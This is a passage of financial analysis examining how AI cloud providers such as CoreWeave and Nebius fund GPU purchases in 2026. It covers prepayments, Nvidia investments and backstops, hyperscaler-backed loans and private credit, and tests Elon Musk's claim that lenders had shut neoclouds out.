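These examples from Second Order by TKN also suggest why it's hard to generalize about more than 200 neoclouds. Published loan terms mostly come from companies trying to borrow hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and a bank usually won't market a loan unless it thinks investors might want it. The figures leave out companies that banks turned away early and companies that never needed to ask for a loan.

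## Who else provides money when bond buyers withdraw?

GPU lenders finance 60 to 90 percent of the equipment, so a neocloud has to raise the rest elsewhere. In 2026 CoreWeave raised much of it by selling bonds. When bond buyers began to demand 16 or 18 percent, the company turned to customers and suppliers. All the alternatives to bonds also have drawbacks.

### Customers who pay in advance

CoreWeave's customers paid it $2.1 billion in advance in the third quarter, and the company expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits by early 2027. Global Data Center Hub reports that more than $3 billion of that is for capacity already running. CoreWeave has presumably paid for most of those GPUs, so it can spend the money on new ones.

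Customers agree to this because GPUs are scarce. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals in July, and some of these wanted up to the full value of the contract upfront. They assume a one-year rental price of $6.75 an hour for a GB300. At that price, about 420 chips, which together use a megawatt, bring in $24.8 million a year, nearly 90 percent of the $28 million equipment cost. A neocloud whose customer paid for the full year upfront would hardly need a lender, although it would have to find other money for that year's electricity and rent.

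A prepayment costs CoreWeave whatever discount it gives the customer for paying early. The company hasn't disclosed those discounts. If a customer pays a year ahead and gets 5 percent off, the neocloud receives $95 now for $100 of service, which is like borrowing at 5.3 percent. The discount would have to reach about 7 percent before a prepayment cost as much as CoreWeave's average debt, and about 15 percent before it cost as much as notes yielding 18 percent. So Global Data Center Hub is probably right that customers are the company's cheapest source of capital.

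But a neocloud that is paid in advance receives less cash later, while it delivers the service and still has to pay for electricity, rent and loan installments. Prepayments also reduce what it can borrow. In the CoreWeave loan agreements that disclose how lenders value a customer contract, the contract is counted "net of any payments already received", according to Cape Fear Advisors. If a customer prepays $100 million of a $500 million contract, only $400 million counts toward the loan. Some of the $9 billion may therefore replace borrowing instead of adding to it.

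### When CoreWeave has to give the money back

OpenAI and Meta can both recover prepaid fees after a long force majeure delay, and Meta also gets back a proportionate share if its contract ends early. By then CoreWeave will probably have spent much of the money on the site. The customer would have a claim on CoreWeave, but could put more pressure on it by withholding the next payment. If a customer breaches its contract, CoreWeave can keep prepaid money to cover what the customer owes.

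CoreWeave moved $1.9 billion of customer prepayments out of deferred revenue in the third quarter "as contracts became cancellable". Deferred revenue is money a company has received for services it still has to provide. A prepayment belongs there while the customer is committed to the contract, but it is more like a deposit if the customer has the right to cancel and ask for the money back. The change took no cash out of CoreWeave, but the company could be less sure of keeping the $1.9 billion, which was about a third of the cash it held at the end of June.

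CoreWeave didn't explain why the contracts became cancellable. A site may have been late, or the contracts may have reached a date after which they allowed cancellation. The company had already moved $1.3 billion out of deferred revenue in the first quarter. By the end of June it no longer included that money in any customer liability, and it didn't disclose where the money went. It may have applied the money to new contracts or returned it.

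Prepayments also depend on the GPU shortage continuing. If customers could easily rent GPUs elsewhere, they would have little reason to pay a year ahead, and lenders would grow more nervous at the same time.

### Nvidia as a shareholder

Nvidia sells most neoclouds their chips and buys their shares. It invested $2 billion in Nebius in 2026 and planned to invest $1 billion in Nscale around November 16, although Cape Fear Advisors had found no confirmation of the Nscale payment by December 5. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) put Nvidia's stakes in AI startups and neoclouds that buy its chips at $101 billion in August. Much of that is in AI developers. Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, reports nearly $50 billion of investments in leading AI labs.

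Nvidia also gives its customers more time to pay. Tunguz found that the average wait for payment had risen from 45 to 60 days. On quarterly revenue of $96 billion, the extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion of additional credit, though this covers all of Nvidia's customers, not only neoclouds.

An investment like this can create demand for Nvidia's chips. Suppose a neocloud has $10 million of its own and can borrow 70 percent of the cost of its GPUs. It can buy $33 million of them. If Nvidia then buys $20 million of new shares in the company, the neocloud has $30 million, can borrow $70 million and can buy $100 million of GPUs.

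Nvidia has paid $20 million for shares and sold an extra $67 million of GPUs. At its gross margin of 75 percent, it makes $50 million on those sales, so it is still $30 million ahead if the shares become worthless. In practice, some of the equipment comes from other suppliers. Lenders provided the other $47 million, so they have more money at risk than Nvidia and no profit on the chips to offset a loss.

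In August 2026, Nvidia could probably have sold those GPUs to other buyers, although the example assumes it could not. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts that demand was well above what the company could supply. During a shortage, Nvidia's support mostly changes who gets the chips. That still benefits Nvidia by making it less dependent on hyperscalers.

The circularity would matter more once supply caught up with demand, since some orders might then exist only because Nvidia was paying for part of them. Nvidia would also struggle to withdraw its support because it has promised to buy large amounts of memory and other components. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion in November.

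### Nvidia's promise to rent unsold GPUs

Nvidia's other form of support, which SemiAnalysis calls a backstop, costs it nothing at first. Nvidia promises to rent a neocloud's GPUs at agreed prices, usually for six years, if the neocloud can't find enough customers. In return, it takes a share of whatever the neocloud earns above those prices. ZanKore's $3.1 billion loan in Indonesia was pending a contract of this kind.

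Nishball and colleagues give an example in which Nvidia guarantees $3.68 an hour for a GB300 in the first year and takes 40 percent of any rent above that. The first row of the table shows their example, and the other two apply the same terms to lower rents.

| Market rent per hour | Neocloud receives | Nvidia receives |
|---|---|---|
| $6.75 | $5.52 | $1.23 |
| $5.00 | $4.47 | $0.53 |
| $3.00 | $3.68 | Loses $0.68, if it can rent the GPU out at $3.00 |

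The neocloud gives up about 18 percent of its revenue over the six years. Its expected annual return is 25.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent if it could have built the cluster without Nvidia. Usually it couldn't have, because lenders wouldn't have accepted a business that relied on one-year rentals.

Lenders will lend with Nvidia's backstop because they can work out whether Nvidia's payments alone would cover the loan. They want those payments, after running costs, to be at least 1.3 times the loan payments. In the example, the guaranteed price averages $2.36 an hour over six years, which SemiAnalysis puts at the low end. A megawatt would then bring in $8.7 million a year, or $6.0 million after $2.7 million for electricity and the building. If the neocloud borrowed 70 percent of the $28 million for equipment over six years at 9 percent, it would owe $4.4 million a year. The $6.0 million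 is about 1.37 times that amount, so the loan just qualifies.

The neocloud's owners would do much worse, receiving about $9.7 million over six years on the $8.4 million they had put in, before paying for staff and repairs. The backstop therefore protects the lenders almost completely but leaves the owners with a return near zero.

Nvidia can lose more on a backstop than on an investment in shares. Six years at $2.36 an hour comes to $124,000 per GPU, while the equipment costs about $67,000. In the extreme case, where Nvidia had to pay for the whole period and had no use for the machines, it would pay out more than it received for them. Assuming all $67,000 went to Nvidia at a 75 percent margin, the company would lose money overall only if the GPUs rented for less than about $1.40 an hour on average. Rents that low would probably mean that Nvidia was also having trouble selling new chips.

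Nvidia also guarantees up to $3.5 billion of AI cloud partners' data center lease obligations, according to a company disclosure quoted in Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*. It has signed leases of about 15 years itself, which it expects to pass on to other companies.

### The $500 billion financing platforms

In August, Nvidia (2026) announced plans for financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. Nvidia hopes the platforms will raise more than $500 billion from other investors "over time", but no single fund or customer has been promised that amount. The partners had signed memorandums of understanding and still had to complete final agreements.

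Roytburg (2026), in *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded*, explains how the platforms might work. A separate company would raise money, buy GPUs and lease them to an AI company, using the lease payments to repay its debt. Investment firms such as Apollo and KKR would place that debt with insurers and pension funds. A neocloud that leased its chips this way would need to raise much less money for them, but it would give up ownership of the chips and whatever they earn after the lease ends.

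Nvidia may guarantee part of the GPUs' later value, up to 25 percent of a project. In the earlier example, the GPUs cost $100 million, and the lender was still owed $27.3 million when the customer left after three years. If the 25 percent refers to the equipment's cost, Nvidia's guarantee could cover $25 million of that debt.

It isn't clear how much of this money neoclouds will get. As of December 5, Cape Fear Advisors could not tell from company filings whether SpaceX's GPU lease, which involves four of the six partners, was the first deal under the plan. Huang had also resigned in November. Colette Kress, the finance chief and now interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia's commitment to customers and partners would not change, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). That general assurance doesn't settle the terms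 of agreements the partners have yet to sign.

### Is it circular?

Kress responded to the criticism in August: "We know some will call this circular financing. We see it differently." She argued that AI labs have real customers and too little computing power, and that others can use Nvidia's chips if one customer's plans change. She said Nvidia wasn't making loans and that independent investors judged every deal on its merits. She added that under the backstop "we get paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent.

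The demand was real in 2026, when rents were rising and customers were paying in advance. Nvidia points out that its A100 chip, introduced in 2020, is still in commercial use, which supports its claim that a GPU can be worth something to a second customer.

The claim about independent judgment is weaker. As SemiAnalysis describes it, lenders start from the terms of a hyperscaler-backed loan and substitute Nvidia's credit rating. They decide how much to lend by assuming that Nvidia has to pay. The best lenders also look closely at the neocloud's customers and operations, but Nvidia's promise makes the loan possible. SemiAnalysis sells data and advice to lenders in this market, so it has some interest in the market's growth. Its article compares Nvidia to a central bank, which lends when others won't, but unlike a central bank, Nvidia sells borrowers the GPUs they are borrowing to buy.

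Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, calls Nvidia's guarantee of later GPU values "in a certain sense, a price cut". In the earlier loan example, if the guarantee reduced the rate on the $70 million loan from 11 to 7 percent, the neocloud would save $7.3 million in interest, about 7 percent of the price of the GPUs. Nvidia would still report the full price as revenue and would show a cost only if it had to pay under the guarantee.

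Thompson worries more about whose money is involved. Insurers and pension funds look for safe investments, so losses on GPU debt could reach people who never chose to invest in AI. Joseph Moore, a Morgan Stanley analyst, sees the outside money as an advantage because it makes the financing less circular. Both can be right, because if other investors provide most of the money, Nvidia finances less of the demand for its own chips but savers bear more of the risk.

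### Hyperscalers that make a loan cheaper

A contract with a hyperscaler lets a neocloud borrow more cheaply, though it doesn't directly provide money. According to Nishball and colleagues, lenders set the rate by taking the hyperscaler's own borrowing cost and adding a margin for the risk that the neocloud won't deliver. When CoreWeave borrowed at 5.9 percent on the fixed-rate part of DDTL 4.0, Meta's five-year bonds yielded about 5.0 percent, so the margin was about 0.9 percentage points.

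The same method helps explain why CoreWeave's next Meta-backed loan was more expensive. It was expected to yield 7 to 7.5 percent, up 1.1 to 1.6 points. Meta's own five-year rate had risen by about 0.85 points, to 5.85 percent. More than half of the increase therefore came from Meta's higher borrowing costs rather than greater doubts about CoreWeave.

In SemiAnalysis's model, paying 10 percent instead of 5.62 percent for financing cuts a neocloud's pre-tax profit margin from 14.8 to 5.4 percent. To get the cheaper loan, the neocloud has to accept the lower rents of a long contract and depend more heavily on one customer. Lenders can count only on what that customer has firmly agreed to buy. MBI Deep Dives reports that Meta agreed to buy $12 billion of capacity from Nebius by 2027, with an option on another $15 billion. The option may turn into revenue, but a careful lender wouldn't lend much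 against it.

A hyperscaler could go further and guarantee the loan itself. Lenders would then hardly need to worry about whether the neocloud delivered. But a company that guarantees a project's debt may have to show that it doesn't control the project, or else report the debt as its own. Meta faces this question at its Louisiana data center because it has guaranteed part of the site's future value. It concluded that it doesn't control the venture and keeps the debt off its balance sheet, but its auditor singled out that judgment for special attention. This accounting risk is probably one reason hyperscalers prefer to sign contracts rather than guarantee loans.

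SemiAnalysis warns that hyperscalers can't back trillions of dollars of computing, and wrote in July that lenders' interest "drops off almost entirely" without a five-year contract of this kind. That slightly overstates the problem, since CoreWeave's DDTL 5.0 loan had no such customer behind it, though CoreWeave had to guarantee the loan itself.

### Private credit funds

Private credit funds lend directly to companies, using money from insurers, pension funds and other large investors. They don't have to sell a loan to dozens of buyers in a bad week, as Volta's banks tried to do. According to SemiAnalysis, private credit and private equity firms led the lending to the first large neoclouds, while most banks were still learning how the business worked.

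The funds have plenty of money. Apollo alone managed about $1.05 trillion at the end of June. But they rarely publish their rates, so it's hard to say what a neocloud would have paid them in the autumn. The nearest public figures are for CoreWeave's first GPU loan and Fermi's equipment loans, which range from about 12 to 17 percent. A private loan at 15 percent wouldn't much help a neocloud that couldn't afford a bond at that rate.

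Insurers like long-lasting investments because they owe money to customers decades from now. A data center with a 15-year lease suits them better than a GPU loan that ends after five years, so it may be easier to find private money for the building than for the chips.

Private lenders were also becoming more selective. 金融界 reported in late October that Carlyle had passed on several recent deals to keep its investments diversified. Armen Panossian, co-chief executive of Oaktree, said his firm had become very careful about the structure and quality of data center deals. The managers of Diameter Capital Partners doubted the technology industry's apparent belief that it could borrow without limit. KKR was avoiding remote data centers. It is also one of Nvidia's six partners, so Nvidia's platforms may raise much of their money from investors who already had doubts about AI debt.

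### Shares and convertible notes

Unlike the other investors in this list, shareholders never have to be repaid. In the third quarter, CoreWeave started a program to sell up to 35 million new shares. Instead of paying interest, the company gives the buyers a share of its future profits, and the lower the share price, the more it gives up for each dollar it raises.

CoreWeave's market value was $22.4 billion on November 10, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026). Raising $1 billion in new shares at that price would give the buyers about 4 percent of the company. CoreWeave could not raise everything it needed that way. If lenders covered 70 percent of the roughly $80 billion of equipment for its unfinished capacity, it would have to find the other $24 billion, more than the whole company was worth. It needed less than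 that, because it had already bought some of the equipment and stronger customers would allow larger loans, but share sales could meet only a small part of the need.

Convertible notes cost much less in interest than ordinary bonds, and CoreWeave sold $4.2 billion of them in the third quarter. Nebius pays 2.63 percent on one of its issues. At that rate, a company borrowing $1 billion would save about $154 million a year compared with an 18 percent bond. In exchange, the company gives up part of the gain if its shares rise far enough. If they don't, it probably has to repay the notes in cash just when lenders are reluctant to lend.

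Raising money is harder for a new neocloud, according to SemiAnalysis. The company needs shareholders' money to pay deposits on equipment and show customers that it can deliver, but shareholders want to see a customer and a lender before they invest. Nvidia's backstop helps because it can take the place of the customer.

### Does the risk return to the same few companies?

Tucker Roberts, the Citadel Securities analyst, argued in October that most of the debt neoclouds still needed to raise might ultimately depend on large technology companies, which had to borrow heavily themselves. Their support could be an explicit guarantee, a long contract, or investors' unspoken assumption that a chipmaker or hyperscaler would rescue a troubled project. If Roberts is right, an investor who moves from CoreWeave's bonds to a loan backed by Meta or Nvidia reduces the risk of loss on that investment but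 may become more exposed to companies that many other AI investments also depend on.

The best evidence for this comes from Nvidia's credit default swaps. In July, reports that Nvidia might guarantee up to $250 billion for OpenAI's data centers in Ohio pushed the yearly cost of insuring Nvidia's debt from 40 to 82 basis points, according to Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial, whom Gerut cites. The final guarantee was capped at $105 billion. Investors evidently treated the guarantee as a risk to Nvidia well before it had to pay anything. Swap prices for Nvidia, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX reached record highs in late October, but general worries about AI and these companies' own borrowing could explain much of that.

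The pricing of CoreWeave's Meta-backed loans also fits this argument, since a rise in Meta's borrowing costs raises CoreWeave's too. Prepayments fit it as well, because a customer that pays in advance takes on some of the risk that the neocloud will fail, as a lender would.

However, Nvidia's known guarantees for neoclouds are small compared with its revenue. Its maximum exposure under all its guarantees was $108.5 billion in August, less than the $115.8 billion of revenue it reported for the following quarter. Only $3.5 billion of that exposure was for AI cloud partners' leases. Almost all the rest was for OpenAI's campus, where the first guarantees should take effect in fiscal 2029. The $3.5 billion doesn't include Nvidia's shareholdings or its promises to rent unsold GPUs, so its full exposure to neoclouds is larger. Even so, these figures don't suggest neoclouds alone could bring down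 Nvidia. A general fall in demand for AI would be more dangerous, because Nvidia would sell fewer chips just as more companies called on its guarantees.

Neoclouds and their lenders also still bear much of the risk. Meta doesn't have to pay for computing that CoreWeave fails to deliver, and Nvidia's guarantee of future GPU values would cover at most a quarter of a project. Roberts's argument therefore applies better to new GPU loans than to neoclouds' existing debt. No hyperscaler or chipmaker has guaranteed CoreWeave's unsecured notes, and their 18 percent yield suggests that investors don't expect one to rescue them.

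## Was Musk right that lenders had shut neoclouds out?

Elon Musk wrote that companies with hardly any revenue outside AI data centers could barely borrow at all. Six weeks later, in early December 2026, investors offered more than $10 billion for a $4.35 billion loan to one such company, CoreWeave. His claim was much closer to the truth for unsecured bonds and new companies than for loans backed by a strong customer.

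### The post and the remark it answered

The exchange started with an earlier post in which Musk predicted "a lot of stranded compute in partially complete data centers", meaning chips that nobody can use because the building isn't ready. On October 25 Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor who owns land with power connections, quoted that prediction and said that, from what he was seeing, neoclouds were "disorganized and poorly capitalized", though he thought some were better than others. He also criticized hyperscalers, saying they took three months to agree on a nondisclosure agreement. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya warns neoclouds are undercapitalized as stranded compute risk grows* (2026) reproduces his post. TechSpot's *Elon Musk predicts mass extinction for AI cloud companies* adds that he expected unused computing capacity to become a problem in 2027.

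Musk answered "Pretty much" and wrote that "as of the past few weeks" debt markets had almost entirely shut off any company without "substantial revenue independent of AI data centers". He said SpaceX had closed $40 billion of debt for GPUs, but that the company was investment grade and had income from rocket launches and Starlink, its satellite internet service. Of the neoclouds, he said, "Some will make it through, but not many" (Woollacott, 2026, *Neocloud market set for brutal consolidation, Elon Musk warns*).

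Palihapitiya and Musk made different claims. Lenders can refuse a poorly capitalized company while still lending to its competitors. Musk said that lenders had turned away a whole class of companies, regardless of their individual merits.

### SpaceX's own neocloud business

SpaceX competes with the companies Musk was writing about. MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026) describes its neocloud business as rapidly growing. SpaceX rents computing power at both of its Colossus data centers to Anthropic, Ehsan writes in *Elon Musk's New Role*. Google agreed in June to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion in total, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026).

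At the end of September, SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity, about as much as CoreWeave was running, though the two companies may not measure it the same way. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that the segment that includes SpaceX's GPU rentals brought in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, up from $813 million a year earlier. The $7.56 billion was 52 percent of SpaceX's revenue. The segment also sells the Grok chatbot and the coding tool Cursor, so not all of its revenue comes from renting out GPUs.

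Musk therefore stood to gain if lenders and customers believed him. Weaker neoclouds would bid less for chips and powered buildings, and customers worried about their supplier's survival might prefer SpaceX. He said SpaceX did not intend to buy neoclouds, which rules out the motive of buying them cheaply but not these other two. Palihapitiya also had an interest, since he owns the kind of site that becomes more valuable if power is the main shortage.

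Musk's claim could still be right. The yield on CoreWeave's notes had passed 16 percent ten days before the post, so he was commenting on a sell-off that was already visible. But he gave no examples of neoclouds that lenders had refused, and the only deal he described was his own.

### What had SpaceX signed by October 25?

The *Financial Times* reported on October 7 that SpaceX was in talks to raise $40 billion. *Elon Musk predicts neocloud shakeout as credit for AI infrastructure dries up* (Wheatley, 2026) summarizes the plan as about $10 billion of bank loans and $30 billion of investment-grade debt. Apollo was leading the financing, and Pimco was among the possible lenders.

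On October 24, the day before Musk's post, SpaceX signed a binding commitment letter for a GPU lease with a company that Apollo manages. The two sides had not yet signed the lease itself or set the interest rate. *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (secwatch.observer, 2026) summarizes the terms. Bloomberg reported on the day of the post that the two sides were still discussing pricing.

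"Closed" was therefore the wrong word, because a financing normally closes when the parties sign the final agreements. SpaceX was more careful the next day, calling the deal the largest-ever "committed" GPU financing (Miller, 2026, *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players*). Reuters' *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* (2026) said the company aimed to finalize the deal by the end of the year.

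The mistake matters less than it might seem. A binding commitment is much firmer than talks, and few neoclouds could have got one of that size in October. But Musk was citing SpaceX as proof that a company with other revenue could still borrow, and on October 25 nobody knew what the money would cost.

SpaceX signed the lease on December 1 and filed its terms on December 4. They had changed quite a lot:

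| | Commitment letter, October 24 | Lease, December 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid before the equipment is bought | Nothing mentioned | 15%, or about $7.7 billion |
| Amount financed | About $40 billion | About $43.6 billion |
| Principal repaid each quarter | One-twentieth | One-nineteenth |
| Interest rate | Not set | About 8.28%, fixed |

In between, Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing*, put the deal at $44 billion. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) treats the December figure as an increase on that, but the two figures more likely refer to the same debt. The lease covers up to $51.3 billion of equipment. Debt funds 85 percent of that, or up to $43.6 billion, and SpaceX funds the rest itself.

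### How the lease works

Suppose a batch of GPUs costs $100 million. SpaceX pays $15 million before the purchase, and the Apollo-managed company buys the GPUs with that and $85 million of its own funding. SpaceX then pays rent for 19 quarters. Each payment includes $4.5 million of principal plus interest on the outstanding balance, so the payments fall from about $6.2 million to about $4.6 million. Interest totals roughly $17.6 million. At the end, SpaceX can buy the GPUs for a nominal sum.

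Economically, this is very close to a secured loan for 85 percent of the price. SpaceX keeps the GPUs if they are still useful in the sixth year, and it bears the loss if they aren't. *Elon Musk Says Debt Markets Have Shut Out AI 'Neoclouds'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Musk had described most of the borrowing as callable, meaning that SpaceX could repay it early. SpaceX can end the lease early, but it would have to pay the outstanding balance plus a make-whole amount, which makes that option less valuable than it sounds.

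SpaceX had used leases for AI equipment before. *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year* (Pau and Weinberg, 2026), citing a confidential prospectus, reports that the company's debt rose from $14 billion to about $23 billion during 2025, much of it tied to a lease with the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. The new lease could add almost twice that total.

The main difference from CoreWeave's GPU loans is that the lessor relies on SpaceX as a whole. Second Order by TKN estimates that payments would be about $3.2 billion a quarter once every batch was running. SpaceX's revenue outside its AI segment was $7.0 billion in the third quarter. Starlink and rocket launches could therefore probably support the lease even if the AI business did badly, although they have large costs of their own.

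SpaceX has substantial revenue outside AI, as Musk said, but not enough to pay for its whole AI expansion. The company expected to invest $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter alone, at least five times its quarterly revenue from everything else, so it also needs lenders to believe in AI.

The lease doesn't protect SpaceX from the stranded chips Musk warned about, either. SpaceX hasn't named the data centers where the new GPUs will go, and rent on each batch starts at delivery, which it expects in the first half of 2027. If a data center isn't ready when the GPUs arrive, SpaceX would be paying for idle GPUs, much like a neocloud.

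### Which kinds of lending had stopped?

Musk wrote about "debt markets" in general, but neoclouds borrow in several ways, and the answer is different for each.

| Type of debt | Main evidence from autumn 2026 | Could neoclouds borrow? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsecured junk bonds | Nebius shelved a sale; CoreWeave's notes yielded about 16% to 18% | Not at a price most could afford |
| Loans to new companies | Volta's banks offered lenders more than 11% | At a high price, and possibly not at all |
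| Loans backed by a strong customer | CoreWeave's $4.35 billion loan against a Meta contract | Yes, for slightly more than in March |
| Bridge loans | $3.5 billion for Nebius, $925 million drawn by Core Scientific | Yes, for a year |

Musk was most clearly right about unsecured junk bonds. Neoclouds had stopped selling new ones, and CoreWeave later ruled out selling more unsecured debt before 2028 at the yields then on offer. His phrase "the past few weeks" was also quite accurate, since CoreWeave had raised $4.2 billion from convertible notes as recently as September. The rest of the junk-bond market was fairly calm in October, which also supports him because it shows that investors were avoiding neoclouds rather than risky debt in general.

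Even here, the market was shut only in the sense that few companies could afford the price.

The evidence on loans to new companies is harder to interpret. Musk's description may well fit Volta, which still hadn't announced by early December that its loan had closed, though it could have found the money elsewhere.

Cape Fear Advisors listed financings that companies had announced but not completed by December 5, and found them waiting for things like a supplier's promise, an export license or money from shareholders. These other unfinished deals therefore don't prove that lenders were refusing to lend.

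Companies that banks turned away early don't appear in the news, so Musk's claim could be more accurate for the smallest neoclouds than the published deals suggest. Finding out would require a survey of lenders or borrowers.

Unfinished buildings make these loans riskier. On the day of Musk's post, 24/7 Wall St., citing The Information, reported that AI tenants were demanding penalties of more than $5 million a day for late delivery, up from around $1 million earlier in the year. At that rate, a seven-month delay would cost a developer over $1 billion. Lenders have good reason to avoid a new company that could owe that much before collecting any rent.

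CoreWeave's new loan, backed by a contract with a strong customer, Meta, is the best evidence against Musk. 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026) reports that the banks cut the margin on the six-year loan from 3.25 to 3 percentage points over the benchmark rate and sold it at 98.75 cents on the dollar. By contrast, the margin on DDTL 5.5 rose during its sale in August.

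金融界 puts orders for the loan at more than $10 billion, while EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) puts them at more than $8 billion. Both totals probably exaggerate demand, because investors often ask for more of a popular loan than they want, expecting to receive only part of it. The lower margin is better evidence of demand, since banks don't offer lenders less interest when demand is weak.

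CoreWeave paid 0.75 percentage points more on the loan than on the floating-rate part of its first Meta-backed loan, in March. On $4.35 billion, that comes to about $33 million a year. The increase is unwelcome for CoreWeave, but lenders were far from closing the market.

The prices of CoreWeave's other debt suggest that lenders had not become more relaxed since October. Its notes due in 2032 still yielded about 16 percent while the banks were selling the loan, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026). Investors were as worried about the company as when Musk wrote his post, but they were still eager to lend against its contract with Meta.

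CoreWeave was borrowing more slowly, however. It had raised about $29 billion earlier in the year, nearly all of it by the end of September, or a little over $3 billion a month. From October to early December it arranged $4.35 billion, or about $2 billion a month. Adding or removing one large loan would change that comparison completely, but a drop of about a third describes CoreWeave's borrowing better than "almost entirely shut off".

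Two companies with no business like Starlink to fall back on got bridge loans. Nebius signed its $3.5 billion loan with Citi eight days before Musk's post, well within the "past few weeks" he referred to. Core Scientific, CoreWeave's landlord, had drawn $925 million of its one-year loan by early December.

Bridge lenders protect themselves by requiring quick repayment. Core Scientific has to repay them first with money from any new debt, share sales, asset sales or tenant's termination fee. But if Musk is right about 2027, these companies will only have postponed the problem by a year, and the bridge lenders will face it too.

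### Can a customer's revenue replace a company's own?

Musk's rule is about the borrower and gets several comparisons wrong. Lenders were already treating neoclouds very differently from one another in September. Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave Pays SOFR +5.5%. Nebius Pays +2.5%* compared CoreWeave's August loan with Nebius's July loan. Nebius's stronger customer can explain much of the gap of three percentage points, but Musk's rule can't, because both companies depend on AI data centers.

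Feeley gave a better version of the rule on the day of the post, asking whether a borrower has "a source of repayment that does not depend on the price of compute". Meta sells advertising, and it owes CoreWeave the agreed rent even if GPUs become cheap. CoreWeave's loan therefore meets Feeley's test, though not Musk's.

A comparison with SpaceX shows how completely a customer's revenue can replace the borrower's own. CoreWeave told investors in November that the loan would finance more than 90 percent of the equipment's cost, Cape Fear Advisors reports. SpaceX got 85 percent. The interest rates are harder to compare because SpaceX's is fixed and CoreWeave's floats:

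| | CoreWeave's Meta-backed loan | SpaceX's lease |
|---|---|---|
| Company's credit rating | Junk | Investment grade |
| Share of equipment financed | More than 90% | 85% |
| Yearly cost | About 7.4%, floating | About 8.28%, fixed |
| Rough margin over a comparable benchmark | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |

The 7.4 percent is an estimate. The banks first marketed CoreWeave's loan at a yield of 7.6 percent or more, then cut the margin by a quarter of a point. That implies a base rate of about 4.1 percent. The SpaceX margin assumes that Treasury yields were still near 5 percent, as in October. The comparison is rough, especially since SpaceX was borrowing ten times as much and a larger deal has to attract more reluctant lenders. But a junk-rated neocloud with the right customer clearly wasn't at much of a disadvantage to Musk's own company.

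Feeley's version has exceptions too. CoreWeave's August loan reportedly relies in part on Anthropic, whose ability to pay depends heavily on AI, and Nebius's bridge loan isn't tied to any one customer's contract. In both cases the lenders asked for something extra, such as a higher margin, a guarantee or repayment within a year. Borrowers without a strong customer tended to pay more or accept stricter terms, and only the weakest may have found no lender at all.

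Some of what Musk presented as a sudden change had already been true for months by October. SemiAnalysis wrote in July that lenders had largely lost interest in projects without a five-year hyperscaler contract.

Revenue from a customer also helps only the lenders with a claim on that customer's contract. Ehsan (2026), in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*, points out that CoreWeave's shareholders may be the last to be paid. Its noteholders aren't much better placed. And most neoclouds will never sign a contract with Meta.

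A company with independent revenue also doesn't necessarily have spare cash. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion in its latest results before Musk's post because it was spending so much on data centers and chips. Lenders trusted Meta because they expected its advertising business to keep earning money for years, and because it could cut its investment if necessary.

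### CoreWeave's reply

A CoreWeave spokesperson responded to Musk by telling *Fortune* that the AI cloud market "is not a monolith". The spokesperson argued that lenders distinguish speculative capacity from companies with creditworthy customers, contracted revenue, a record of delivering and "differentiated technology".

The company had an obvious interest in saying this eleven days after its bonds had collapsed, but the loan market soon supported most of it. The Meta-backed loan confirmed that customers and contracts matter a great deal. A record of delivering probably matters too, since Volta had none and had to offer lenders more than CoreWeave did.

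The part about technology is less convincing. CoreWeave uses much the same technology for all its customers, yet the effective rates on its GPU loans range from 7 to 15 percent.

The reply also doesn't mention CoreWeave's unsecured notes. Lenders do distinguish between borrowers, and in October they put CoreWeave in the weaker group for unsecured debt.

### Is capital short for everyone?

Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, gave a different explanation two days before Musk's post. He told CNBC there was a "shortage of capital" for AI infrastructure because the industry was competing for money with governments, which were borrowing heavily to fund their deficits.

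If Slok is right that capital is short for everyone, even strong borrowers should pay more, and the weakest should drop out because they can't afford the higher rates. If Musk is right that lenders are rejecting companies that depend on AI, a company with other revenue should be able to borrow on normal terms.

SpaceX's lease fits Slok's explanation better. Its 8.28 percent rate is well above the average of about 6 percent that investment-grade technology companies were paying, and SpaceX had to put up 15 percent of the cost, which the October letter hadn't mentioned. Meta and other strong borrowers were also paying more than a year earlier. But a general shortage can't explain why CoreWeave's notes yielded more than twice as much as a loan to its own subsidiary, so investors must also have had doubts about CoreWeave itself.

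Slok may be right, but his employer, Apollo, benefits when capital is scarce because it can then charge more for it. Apollo signed the commitment letter with SpaceX the day after he spoke.

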